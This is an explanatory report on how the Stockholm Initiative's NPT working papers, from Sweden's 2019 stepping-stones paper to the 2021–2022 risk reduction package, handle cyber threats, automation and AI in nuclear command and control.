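# The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament on cyber threats, artificial intelligence and nuclear risk

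## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear command systems and new technology

The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament is a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that submits joint proposals to the reviews of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It had sixteen members at its founding in 2019 and now has fourteen. Some of its proposals deal with cyber threats, automation and artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems governments use to control nuclear weapons. Readers need to know how the treaty's reviews work, and where software can go wrong between a warning sensor and a launch crew, to judge what became of these proposals.

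### The treaty and the five nuclear-weapon states

The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five parties meet this definition: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty does not cover every nuclear-armed state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

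Every other party has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use (Article III). In return it gets a right to civilian nuclear technology (Article IV) and a commitment by all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament (Article VI). Diplomats usually call this a bargain. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, which the London research group published after the 2026 conference, argues that parties increasingly read the bargain's parts as separate obligations, whereas each part used to support the others.

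Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets. Apart from the ban in Article I on handing control of nuclear weapons to anyone else, the treaty does not govern how nuclear-weapon states command the weapons they already have. Amending it would require the approval of all five of those states. A government that wants, for example, limits on AI in launch decisions therefore has to seek a political commitment instead, and the treaty's reviews are one place where it can ask all five to make one.

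The five also meet by themselves in the P5 process, which began with a conference in London in September 2009. The chair rotates, and Russia held it in 2023 and 2024, followed by China and then, from September 2025, Britain. Most of the recent meetings listed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) took place at expert or working level, and nuclear doctrine (what each state declares about when it might use the weapons) was a regular subject. The process is fragile. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, recalls that it came to a standstill in 2018 after the poisoning of the Skripals in England. A commentary in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) described it as a forum designed for consultation, not negotiation. The commentary found that the five's discussions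 of risk had mostly been limited to telling each other what they regard as dangerous, and that they had no structured discussion of AI.

### How a review cycle works

Parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022, and the parties scheduled the next one for 2026 to make up time. A Preparatory Committee meets in the years before each conference to settle the agenda, dates and rules. For the 2026 conference, it met in Vienna in 2023, Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2025. Under an agreement of 2000, the committee should also try to produce recommendations by consensus, but according to the United Nations it failed to reach consensus on them in 2025.

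When a session ends without agreement, its chair can still write a summary of what delegations said, but delegations may contest even that. In 2023 Iran, with support from Russia and Syria, stopped the committee from listing the chair's factual summary as a working paper. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the next chair withdrew the 2024 summary from formal adoption and issued it as a working paper on the chair's own authority, and the 2025 chair did the same with a set of draft recommendations.

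The Review Conference lasts about four weeks. Three Main Committees divide the subjects, with disarmament in the first. The president then tries to turn the debate into a final document, revising and recirculating the draft as delegations object. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the first draft in 2026 ran to 13 pages and the fifth and last to eight. Comparing successive drafts shows which sentences disappeared and roughly when, but seldom who removed them.

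The draft rules for the 2026 conference, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, allow votes on matters of substance. Under Rule 28, delegates must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus. If a matter still comes to a vote, the president defers the vote for 48 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting can carry it, provided that majority includes more than half of the participating states. However, parties treat consensus as the only way to adopt a final document, so a single objection can block one. They probably rely on consensus because a disarmament text passed against the wishes of the nuclear-armed states would change very little.

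No review conference has agreed a substantive outcome since 2010. The United States blocked one in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the next in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) noted that several countries were ready to hinder agreement in 2026. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the last draft forward, and afterwards told reporters that no state had blocked consensus because there was none to block. A clause about Iran's nuclear programme was a main cause of the failure. A paragraph about AI can therefore be lost because the document containing it fails for unrelated reasons.

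The treaty's legal obligations remain despite the review conference's failure to reach consensus, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed on the closing day, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A consensus document would achieve less than it might seem to, however, because the parties disagree about how far even the documents adopted in 2000 and 2010 bind them.

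Most proposals enter this process as working papers. Any party or group of parties can submit one, and it goes to all delegations under a document number and stays on the record. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists, for example, a paper from New Zealand on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition, six states that press for faster disarmament. A working paper binds nobody, including in some respects its own sponsors, and nuclear-weapon states are not required to answer it. It can give exact wording to whoever drafts the summary or the final document, and show how many governments support that wording. Drafts do not cite their sources. If a phrase from a working paper appears in a later draft, that is evidence of influence, but several groups may have been asking for the same thing.

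### Nuclear risk reduction

The New Agenda Coalition's 2024 paper attributed rising nuclear danger to the failure of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. Many other papers in the reviews address how to make nuclear use less likely while the weapons still exist. Wan's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, defined risk reduction as lowering the possibility that anyone uses nuclear weapons, deliberately or inadvertently. The proposals it collected include pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, crisis hotlines, advance notice of missile tests, and an agreement that states will not interfere by cyber means with each other's nuclear command systems.

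Some non-nuclear-weapon states distrust the idea because they believe the risk lies in the weapons' existence, and they fear that safer arsenals will become a substitute for disarmament. Some nuclear-armed states distrust particular measures because they think a step that reassures an opponent may weaken deterrence or create new ambiguity.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and pass orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions in US doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Planning and force management go on all the time, so a single crisis is easier to follow as a chain of sensing, assessment, decision, order and execution.

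Conventional automation, AI and cyber threats can each disturb that chain. Conventional automation follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand, so the same input gives the same output and an engineer can trace a mistake. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in data. Such a program can handle much messier input, but nobody can list in advance everything it will do. A cyber threat involves an adversary who breaks into a system or corrupts what passes through it, and both kinds of software are exposed. Sources differ on what counts as AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) classifies the rule-based software in missile warning as a narrow form of AI, while this report treats it as automation.

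In the first stage, sensing, satellites and radars look for missile launches, and rule-based programs identify a launch, calculate the trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Newer software is being added alongside these programs. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has a system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, where operators previously had to work from separate ones. An intruder could blind such a system or feed it false tracks, but it can also fail without interference. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, recounts how, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment falsely indicated to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Petrov correctly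 judged the alarm false. Unlike this case, the failures described below for the later stages are hypothetical.

Officers next have to assess whether a warning is real and what it means. One old safeguard is to check it against a second, physically different type of sensor, and ordinary software can make that comparison. AI could go further and search intelligence reports for signs of an attack in preparation. If a model mistakes an exercise for such preparations, staff under pressure may accept its assessment, a tendency known as automation bias, and pass the error up the chain of command as the considered view of their headquarters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared respondents from the US Military Academy with the general public, found the military group less prone to this bias and better calibrated about AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but an experiment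 cannot reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a real alert, and the paper warns that the risks do not all come from individual operators. A cyber attack at this stage might alter the data so that two sensors which disagree appear to agree.

The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to a head of state or a very small group. They have minutes if they plan to fire before incoming missiles land, but could have days or weeks in other crises. Conventional software can display options that planners prepared earlier, and AI could generate new ones or predict an opponent's reply. US Strategic Command has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for this decision, and other governments have made promises of human control that differ in which steps they cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2025) raised the concern that such a promise may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can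 undermine the information the human relies on. A forged video of a rival leader announcing an attack would be enough to do this, particularly if it arrived through a hacked official channel. Shanahan also warns that leaders may not know that AI helped write the assessment in front of them.

An order must then reach the forces in a form they can authenticate, over networks that may themselves be under attack. Automation could in principle replace the person who gives the order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the precedent of the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack had killed the leadership. It also suggests that weaker states might find automation attractive when they are losing ground. Automation may bring a bargaining advantage too. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes experimental work by Schwartz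 and Horowitz which suggests that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. AI could also do more routine tasks at this stage, such as routing messages around damaged links. Communications are the obvious target for an attacker. A corrupted network could, for example, deliver a president's order to strike but not the later order calling it off.

Crews carry out launch orders at the end of the chain of command. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 US instruction that treats command and control as a system to test and expresses the reliability of its procedures as a probability. Automation can run a launch sequence or guide a missile in flight, while AI has a more modest role in maintenance, where algorithms learn from past breakdowns to predict future ones. Some proposals for reducing risk rely on devices that delay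 or disable a launch, such as safing switches. If an intruder tampered with the software that reports a switch's position, a crew could mistake a live missile for a disabled one.

It is hard to establish how much AI these systems already use. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The same month, Mishra and Reiner described narrow AI already in use in those systems for monitoring, detection and maintenance. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI, but Mishra and Reiner also quote Strategic Command's 2025 testimony about moving toward "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects AI to play a larger role in the United States, at first in early-warning sensors and decision support.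 Outsiders have little information about other countries. When SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared China, India and the United States, official positions were so unclear that technical, media and industry reports were crucial.

### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, sensors or communications, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Specialists call this entanglement. The scholar James Acton, whose work Williams cites, has pointed out that some space-based command systems serve both kinds of force, and that a cyber attack could hit them during a conventional crisis. Even if the attacker wanted only to disrupt tanks and aircraft, the victim would see its nuclear communications failing and have to guess whether a nuclear strike was about to follow.

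AI gives armed forces another reason to connect their systems, because it becomes more useful with more data. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US plan to link sensors and commanders across all its services, makes AI central to interpreting incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate it with nuclear command, control and communications. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, by Shanahan's account, and far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so. An AI model installed for non-nuclear purposes can therefore affect what a leader believes about an incoming attack, and a pledge limited to the formal nuclear systems would not cover it.

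## The first stepping stones, 2019 to 2020

In April 2019, four days before the last preparatory session for the Review Conference then due in 2020, Sweden submitted a six-page working paper on how to restart disarmament talks. The paper, *Unlocking disarmament diplomacy through a "stepping stone" approach* (2019), deals mostly with familiar subjects such as arsenals, nuclear tests and doctrine. It also has a short paragraph on cyber threats to nuclear command and control, which was the starting point for the Stockholm Initiative's later proposals on technology.

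### Why small steps

NPT parties had already set out a disarmament agenda in 13 steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010. Its long-standing items include a ban on producing fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium used in warheads), the entry into force of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and a binding promise by the nuclear-weapon states never to use nuclear weapons against states that have none (a "negative security assurance"). Sweden thought every item was valuable but few were ready for action by 2020. Some governments believed the steps would put their national security at too much risk while trust was low. The steps also required smaller, practical measures first, which Sweden called stepping stones. Each was meant to signal an intention to disarm, build trust for the next one, and be achievable in the security conditions of the time.

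*Stepping Stones to Disarmament* (Ingram and Downman, 2019) illustrates the method with negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them. Most nuclear-weapon states attach exceptions to these promises, for instance for an attack with chemical or biological weapons. The established step is a global treaty without exceptions. A stepping stone would be for one state to narrow one of its own exceptions, which it could do without waiting for a rival to follow. Non-nuclear governments would take this as a sign of good faith, and the next request might then be easier to make and to grant.

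Ingram and Downman wrote for BASIC. BASIC's *Swedish Foreign Minister hosts ministerial meeting for Stepping Stones approach* describes the think tank as having initiated the approach and developed it with the government over nine months. Ingram (2021), in *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy*, traces the idea to events on security assurances that the German foreign ministry held between 2016 and 2018, and to an invitation to Stockholm in early 2018. The Swedish foreign ministry funded a series of BASIC roundtables in late 2018 and continued to fund the project in 2019. The two texts of April 2019 share the same four headings: reducing the role of nuclear weapons, rebuilding cooperation, reducing nuclear risks, and improving transparency and control of materials. BASIC helped design the approach, so its favourable accounts are not independent evidence that the approach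 worked.

The approach also competed with a US State Department initiative, Creating the Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, which assumed that relations between states would have to improve before much disarmament could happen. *A BASIC introduction to the Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament* (Ingram, 2019) presented stepping stones as a contribution to that effort that did not depend on its success. They required no prior improvement in relations and no strategic sacrifice from the nuclear-weapon states.

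If a government gives up nothing by taking a measure, other governments learn little about its intentions. Ingram and Downman partly concede this, since they accept that a state might not regard its own stepping stone as significant and place much of the value in the goodwill it shows. Their best historical example is the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which they credit with preparing the way for much larger agreements. But this is a single case, from a period when both leaders turned out to want agreements.

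### Cyber threats first, AI in passing

Sweden placed its technology paragraph among the measures for reducing nuclear risk. In it, Sweden named hypersonic glide vehicles (very fast, manoeuvrable weapons), autonomous platforms and artificial intelligence as potentially destabilising, but proposed no measures for them. It did want action on cyber vulnerabilities, whose effects on confidence and deterrence it called "highly significant and insufficiently understood". Presumably the concern was that a government that suspects an intruder in its command network cannot be sure that an order to retaliate would get through, and in a crisis may feel pressure to fire while it still can.

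Sweden suggested "agreements and best practices to avoid undermining command and control" as a remedy, but did not specify who would agree or what they would promise. The phrase could mean a pact in which states promise not to break into each other's nuclear systems, or equally that each state learns to protect its own systems better, which requires no agreement with an adversary.

Ingram and Downman thought the full step might be a code of conduct limiting offensive cyber tools aimed at nuclear command and control. But they recognized that states might not adopt one, because the incentives to develop such tools are strong and it would be very hard to verify that anyone had stopped. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but not software on a military computer. As a first measure, they therefore proposed that nuclear-weapon states take cyber vulnerabilities into account when they assess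 nuclear risk, and discuss them with each other and with non-nuclear-weapon states. Even this would have been fairly new in the treaty's reviews, because the final documents of earlier conferences had generally not dealt with the subject.

In 2019 AI was one entry in a list of worrying technologies. Sweden did not ask for a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, and the group took up that issue only later.

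Two other proposals in the paper address the same danger. The first was to distinguish clearly between conventional and nuclear delivery systems. Sweden argued that separating them would show that armed forces were not preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and would also reduce the risks of entanglement. The proposal's heading mentions only delivery systems, but the entanglement argument also applies to shared command facilities and communications. Ingram and Downman concentrated on missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Military planners value the flexibility of these missiles, and the United States and Russia seemed to be moving towards more of them, so the pair initially proposed only a dialogue between the two countries about the missiles' purpose.

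Sweden's second proposal was to give leaders more time in a crisis. Some nuclear forces can launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. Sweden acknowledged the main argument for keeping that option. If states took their weapons off alert, each might rush to prepare them again at the start of a crisis, for fear that the other would finish first. But Sweden also pointed to the high risk that a force on high alert would fire because someone had misread a signal. It left the argument unresolved and asked nuclear-weapon states to explore mutual steps, such as agreeing beforehand on how to interpret particular military actions.

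Ingram and Downman list more concrete possibilities, including security switches, the removal of pre-set targets, and storing warheads away from missiles. None is simple, and leaders in Washington and Moscow strongly opposed many of these ideas. A submarine on patrol, for example, cannot store its warheads elsewhere. Still, unlike a cyber agreement, extra time helps whatever the cause of the error. Staff with longer to compare a warning with other evidence are more likely to catch a false one, whether it came from a hacker, a faulty satellite or a badly trained model.

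### Sixteen governments in Stockholm

Sweden's foreign minister, Margot Wallström, presented the paper to the preparatory session and then invited other governments to a meeting in Stockholm on 11 June 2019. Sixteen countries took part: Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia, Finland, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The group was unusual because foreign ministers led it. Other coalitions of non-nuclear-weapon states already existed, and Paul and Ingram (2023) report in *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads* that some diplomats and campaigners doubted that another could add anything.

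The sixteen said very little about technology in their declaration, which the Government Offices of Sweden published as *The Stockholm Ministerial Meeting on Nuclear Disarmament and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2019). The declaration observes that new technology was spurring the development of new nuclear capabilities, but it mentions neither cyber threats nor AI. The ministers listed the topics they had discussed, including doctrine, transparency, security assurances, verification and ways to reduce the risk of nuclear use, and promised to seek stepping stones in these areas. Kazinform's *UN Secretary-General meets participants of the Stockholm Ministerial Meeting* reported that they later presented the declaration to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

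Critics were quick to call this too modest. Sanders-Zakre, in *Brave Political Leadership on Disarmament?*, written for the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, did not think the steps were bad but saw nothing new in them. This is fair to the declaration, but less fair to the Swedish paper behind it, whose cyber proposal went beyond the old agenda. Ingram recounts a deeper objection from abolitionists, who regarded the nuclear-weapon states as acting in bad faith and feared that the initiative would draw governments away from the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Ingram answered that pressure alone had not moved states that consider their weapons essential, and that a government could support both efforts. Some members of the group had joined the ban treaty, though Sweden declined to sign it.

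The membership was also open to criticism. A country under a "nuclear umbrella" has no nuclear weapons of its own but relies on an ally's to deter attack. *Officials Urge Disarmament 'Stepping Stones'* (Taheran, 2019) lists seven of the sixteen members as under the American umbrella: Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Spain. It describes the other nine as nonaligned, although the term fits Kazakhstan only loosely, because the country has close security ties with Russia. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, and SIPRI (2024) counts them as umbrella states, which brings the total to nine of the original sixteen.

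Umbrella states are in an awkward position when they ask others to depend less on nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2023) pointed out that their own security depends partly on these weapons, and that some of them host the weapons or take part in exercises that simulate their use. The criticism became sharper when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO. Paul and Ingram describe a roundtable where participants said that some saw this move, particularly by Sweden, the group's founder, as unbalancing the group and damaging its credibility with Russia, China and many nonaligned states. Paul and Ingram recommended bringing in more nonaligned members and giving leading roles to countries outside Europe and the NATO umbrella.

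The group's defenders saw its mixed membership as its main asset. In *Swedish Initiative Aims to Strengthen the NPT* (2020), Ann Linde, who had by then succeeded Wallström as foreign minister, called it "a source of strength and credibility", because members with different security policies have to bridge their own differences before they approach anyone else. PNND, a network of legislators, likewise expected a group that included American allies to be able to bridge the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states (*High-level meeting in Stockholm injects life into the NPT nuclear disarmament commitments*, 2019). BASIC's *Stockholm Syndrome* described Japan's presence as especially significant, since Japan wanted disarmament but was nervous about any sign that American protection was weakening.

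Some evidence supports the claim about access. Officials from nuclear-weapon states told one of BASIC's roundtables that the initiative had helped to restore an atmosphere of open cooperation. However, they spoke anonymously, to an organisation that had helped to create the approach, and they credited the initiative as a whole rather than its allied members. Access is also worth less if a group has to leave out its more demanding requests to get it, and the text the ministers adopted eight months later gives some grounds for that worry.

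### What the ministers adopted in Berlin

On 25 February 2020 the group met in Berlin and adopted a declaration, which the German Federal Foreign Office published as *The NPT at 50* (2020). Its annex lists 22 stepping stones, which the ministers called short-term, achievable and meaningful actions. Thirteen are addressed to states with nuclear weapons and nine to all states or all parties to the NPT. They range from extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, to visiting Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The list includes no step for members under American protection to reduce their reliance on it.

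Technology appears in the ninth stone, which calls on states with nuclear weapons to hold a "structured dialogue" to assess, minimise and address nuclear risks. The ministers hoped the dialogue would lead to measures such as preventing crises, extending decision times, and minimising "vulnerabilities emerging from disruptive technologies and cyber threats, e.g. on command and control". They set no date or forum for the dialogue and did not say what would count as a result.

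The annex does not name AI, and the ministers did not mention human control. The term "disruptive technologies" is broad enough to include AI, and the Swedish paper makes it likely that at least some of the drafters had it in mind. But a nuclear-weapon state could have fully implemented this stepping stone by discussing only, say, hypersonic missiles and computer security.

The ninth stone is addressed to more states than the Swedish paper, which had directed its risk measures to the five nuclear-weapon states. The ministers added "Nuclear Possessor States", a term they did not define but which must mean the four nuclear-armed countries that the NPT does not recognise. Including them makes sense because a false warning or a hacked network is just as dangerous in South Asia as in Europe. It is less clear how a proposal to an NPT conference would reach governments outside the treaty. The ministers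 were also inconsistent. They included the possessors in the risk dialogue and in a stone on fissile material talks, but addressed the stones on hotlines and entanglement to the nuclear-weapon states alone.

The following table compares the Swedish paper with the Berlin annex on the subjects closest to nuclear command and control.

| Subject | Sweden, April 2019 | Berlin annex, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
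| AI | Named as potentially destabilising, without a proposal | Not named |
| Cyber threats to command and control | Agreements and best practices | Dialogue, including measures to minimise vulnerabilities |
| Decision times | Mutual steps, with arguments for and against launch on warning | Measures to extend them, as part of the same dialogue |
| Conventional and nuclear systems | A clear distinction between delivery systems | Address growing entanglement and reverse it |
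| Crisis communication | Better channels, with hotlines and military contacts as precedents | Hotlines and risk reduction centres |
| Limits on declared use | Consider "sole purpose" and "no first use" | Discuss doctrine and reduce the role of nuclear weapons |

The ministers kept all four of Sweden's practical concerns about command in a crisis: cyber threats, decision time, entanglement and communication. Their cyber proposal was weaker, calling for dialogue instead of agreements and referring to "potential" vulnerabilities where Sweden had called the problem highly significant. They also left out launch on warning. They arguably went further than Sweden on entanglement, because they asked states to reverse the trend and referred to "systems" in general, which can include shared satellites and communications as well as missiles.

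The largest omission from the 22 stepping stones is a Swedish suggestion, unrelated to technology, that nuclear-weapon states consider declaring that they would never use nuclear weapons first, or that the sole purpose of the weapons was to deter or answer nuclear attack. The published texts do not record who objected, if anyone did, but allied governments had a motive. Ingram recalls that Japan opposed such a change in American policy during the Obama administration's review in 2009 because it feared the change would suggest a lack of resolve. Some other omissions may have occurred because fifteen ministers had to approve a list of brief points, and examples and qualifications are the first things cut from such a list.

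The Berlin declaration and its annex list 15 countries, every founding member except Ethiopia. Yet Linde spoke of 16 members the day before the meeting, and German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas after virtual meeting of Stockholm Initiative on Nuclear Disarmament* (2020) again gave the number as 16 that June. The introduction to Arms Control Today's *Can Disarmament Be Revived?* (2021), an interview with Linde, states that all 16 endorsed the stepping stones in February 2020, which the declaration's list does not support. Neither Germany nor Sweden explained Ethiopia's absence in these statements. Ethiopia does not seem to have left the group, because Government Offices of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament* still lists it among the 14 present members.

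The same fifteen governments submitted the annex to the Review Conference as a working paper dated 12 March 2020, the Stockholm Initiative's *Stepping stones for advancing nuclear disarmament* (2020). A footnote in the version prepared for the postponed conference, then due in January 2022, adds 19 supporting states, including Belgium, Cambodia, Denmark, the Philippines and Uruguay. That brought the total to 34, none of which has nuclear weapons of its own. By then the group had already developed the stepping stones on nuclear risk further, in a separate risk reduction package based on the 22 stepping stones (Stockholm Initiative, 2021).

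## The nuclear risk reduction package, 2021 to 2022

The Berlin ministers had asked states with nuclear weapons to hold talks about nuclear risk, but set no forum, date or agenda. In May 2021 the Stockholm Initiative filled in some of these details in a five-page working paper, *A Nuclear Risk Reduction Package* (2021). The members named artificial intelligence, which they had not done in the Berlin annex, and proposed a way to keep nuclear risk under discussion between Review Conferences.

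The package lists passages for the conference to include in its final document. Most set out what the conference should reaffirm, encourage, call for or decide.

### Switzerland's draft and its supporters

Switzerland led the drafting, according to Paul and Ingram. The group asked governments that wanted to co-sponsor the paper to write to the Swiss foreign ministry. The Swiss government's *The danger of nuclear weapons* (2022) calls Switzerland the "driving force" behind the package.

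Twenty states supported the first version, dated 11 May 2021. They were the group's sixteen founding members, including Ethiopia, which had been missing from the Berlin list, plus Belgium, Denmark, Iceland and Luxembourg. The version that the Stockholm Initiative issued in July added Australia, bringing the total to 21. The Stockholm Initiative's *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), the revised version of 12 August, lists 31 states, adding Albania, Bolivia, Greece, Moldova, North Macedonia, Palau, the Philippines, Slovenia, Thailand and Uruguay.

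In July 2021 the five supporters from outside the group were four NATO members and Australia, which is under American nuclear protection. The additions made the list more varied, since Bolivia and Uruguay are neither in NATO nor under that protection. The 31 states also disagreed about the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. When the conference's disarmament committee met on 4 August 2022, Kazakhstan wanted that treaty strengthened, while Belgium called it incompatible with its NATO commitments, according to the NPT Review Conference's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022). Still, the 31 made up only about a sixth of the NPT's parties, and Ethiopia was the only African country among them.

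The text hardly changed in those fifteen months, although international conditions did. In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and in February Russia invaded Ukraine. The revised package still quotes that sentence from the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev. It also still welcomes the "ongoing dialogue" among the five states on strategic stability, whereas Ann Linde, speaking for members of the Stockholm Initiative (2022), told the conference on 3 August that the war had disrupted the previous year's progress.

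Reopening the package's text would probably have been risky. Ethiopia, Indonesia and Kazakhstan kept their names off the statement Linde read because, Paul and Ingram report, most members insisted that it criticise Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All three kept their names on the package, which mentions neither country.

### The parts of the package

In the opening declarations, the conference would reaffirm the "unequivocal undertaking" by the five nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, along with the measures agreed at earlier conferences. It would also acknowledge that it is in humanity's interest that nobody uses nuclear weapons again, and that lowering the present risk is necessary until the weapons are gone. The group described this part as a political signal. The five would concede very little by agreeing to it, since they had accepted most of it before.

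The longest part concerns the five nuclear-weapon states. The conference would encourage them to take "all necessary measures" against nuclear risk, alone or with others, and to be more open about their strategies and doctrines. It would call on them to make risk reduction a standard agenda item at their own meetings. It would also encourage them to work on several subjects, including doctrine and technology, for instance in a working group, and to consider the views of non-nuclear-weapon states and include those states in the effort. The doctrine clause is fairly ambitious. It covers binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, lower alert levels, and commitments not to develop or deploy certain categories of nuclear weapon.

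The measures for all NPT parties are much more general. Governments would take part in confidence-building, help preserve arms control agreements, and foster dialogue that eases tension. The research and education measures include teaching about nuclear risk, further study, a bigger role for women, young people and civil society, and possibly a high-level international conference on nuclear risks. The last part sets out a follow-up process.

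In its introduction, the group promised "clear commitments by the nuclear-weapon States", but the verbs that follow are weaker. In diplomatic texts, "decides" marks a settled matter, "calls on" is a request, and "encourages" is weaker than a request. "Encourage" is the main verb in the part on the five nuclear-weapon states. The group even proposed that the conference "encourage" them to carry out disarmament commitments they had already made. In the 2010 action plan, by contrast, the nuclear-weapon states "commit" to speed up progress on disarmament.

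The soft verb made sense because the five nuclear-weapon states could block any text they disliked, and mild wording gave them less reason to do so. But it is hard to accuse a government of breaking its word when it has only been encouraged to act.

### What the technology clauses ask for

Four clauses bear on the failures that can occur between a warning sensor and a launch crew.

| Paragraph | Who would act | What they would do | Strength |
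|---|---|---|---|
| 8(d)(ii) | The five nuclear-weapon states | Work on preventing miscalculation and accidental use, through hotlines, joint data centres and military contacts | The conference encourages the work and gives the measures as examples |
| 8(d)(iii) | The five nuclear-weapon states | Work on steps against new risks from cyber, AI, machine learning and delivery systems, and consider how technology may lessen risk | The conference encourages the work, with steps as its subject |
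| 8(d)(iv) | The five nuclear-weapon states | Work on how new offensive and defensive systems, dual-capable missiles and counterspace weapons affect nuclear risk | The conference encourages the work, but the clause mentions no steps |
| 10(b)(iii) | Nobody in particular | Research and discuss what emerging technologies mean for nuclear risk | The conference encourages research and dialogue |

Paragraph 8(d)(iii) is the most important of these for AI. In it, the group asked the five to work on "steps to reduce the likelihood" that cyber capabilities, AI and machine learning would create new nuclear risks or make existing ones worse. This request for prevention goes further than an exchange of views, and further than Sweden's 2019 paper, which had only listed AI as a worry.

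The obligation is nevertheless very weak. The clause follows the words "on issues such as", so the five could accept the whole paragraph and choose other issues. If they did choose AI, they would have to work on possible steps but not take any. The group set no deadline and did not say which uses of AI worried it. The clause would cover both a program that sorts maintenance records and one that recommends a nuclear strike, without indicating that the second matters more.

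The package is also narrower than the Berlin annex in some respects. The ninth Berlin stone mentioned cyber threats to command and control, and longer decision times. Neither phrase appears in the package, although lower alert levels would give leaders more time. The Berlin dialogue also included the nuclear-armed countries outside the NPT, while the package is directed at the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. That was more realistic for an NPT document, but it left out India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have very little time to assess a warning because their countries are neighbours. The group submitted both papers to the conference, so the earlier requests still stood.

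At the end of the same clause, the group asks the five to consider how certain technologies "may lessen risks". This was a separate sentence in 2021 and became part of the work on steps in the 2022 version. The group gave no examples, but software that checks one sensor's warning against another's would be one. Including benefits was sensible because the same technology can cause one kind of error and prevent another. It also made the clause easier for governments investing in AI to accept, but it allowed a nuclear-weapon state to report only on the benefits.

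The group did not ask in the package that humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it did not propose banning any use of AI. A state could automate part of its launch procedure and still satisfy paragraph 8(d)(iii), as long as it discussed the risks with the other four. The group was willing to consider prohibitions elsewhere, since the doctrine clause covers commitments not to develop certain nuclear weapons, but it suggested nothing similar for software. The paper gives no reason. Perhaps the members had not yet settled what they wanted to prohibit, or thought that the five would refuse.

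Paragraph 10(b)(iii), on research, is a little more specific about the technology than the clause for the five. It refers to offensive cyber capabilities rather than just "cyber", and to AI "including machine learning". But it isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so universities, think tanks and governments could all respond to it, and none would be at fault for ignoring it. Outside researchers can study how people react to advice from an AI model or how a crisis might escalate, but they can't inspect a classified warning system, so their research can inform the work of the five but not replace it.

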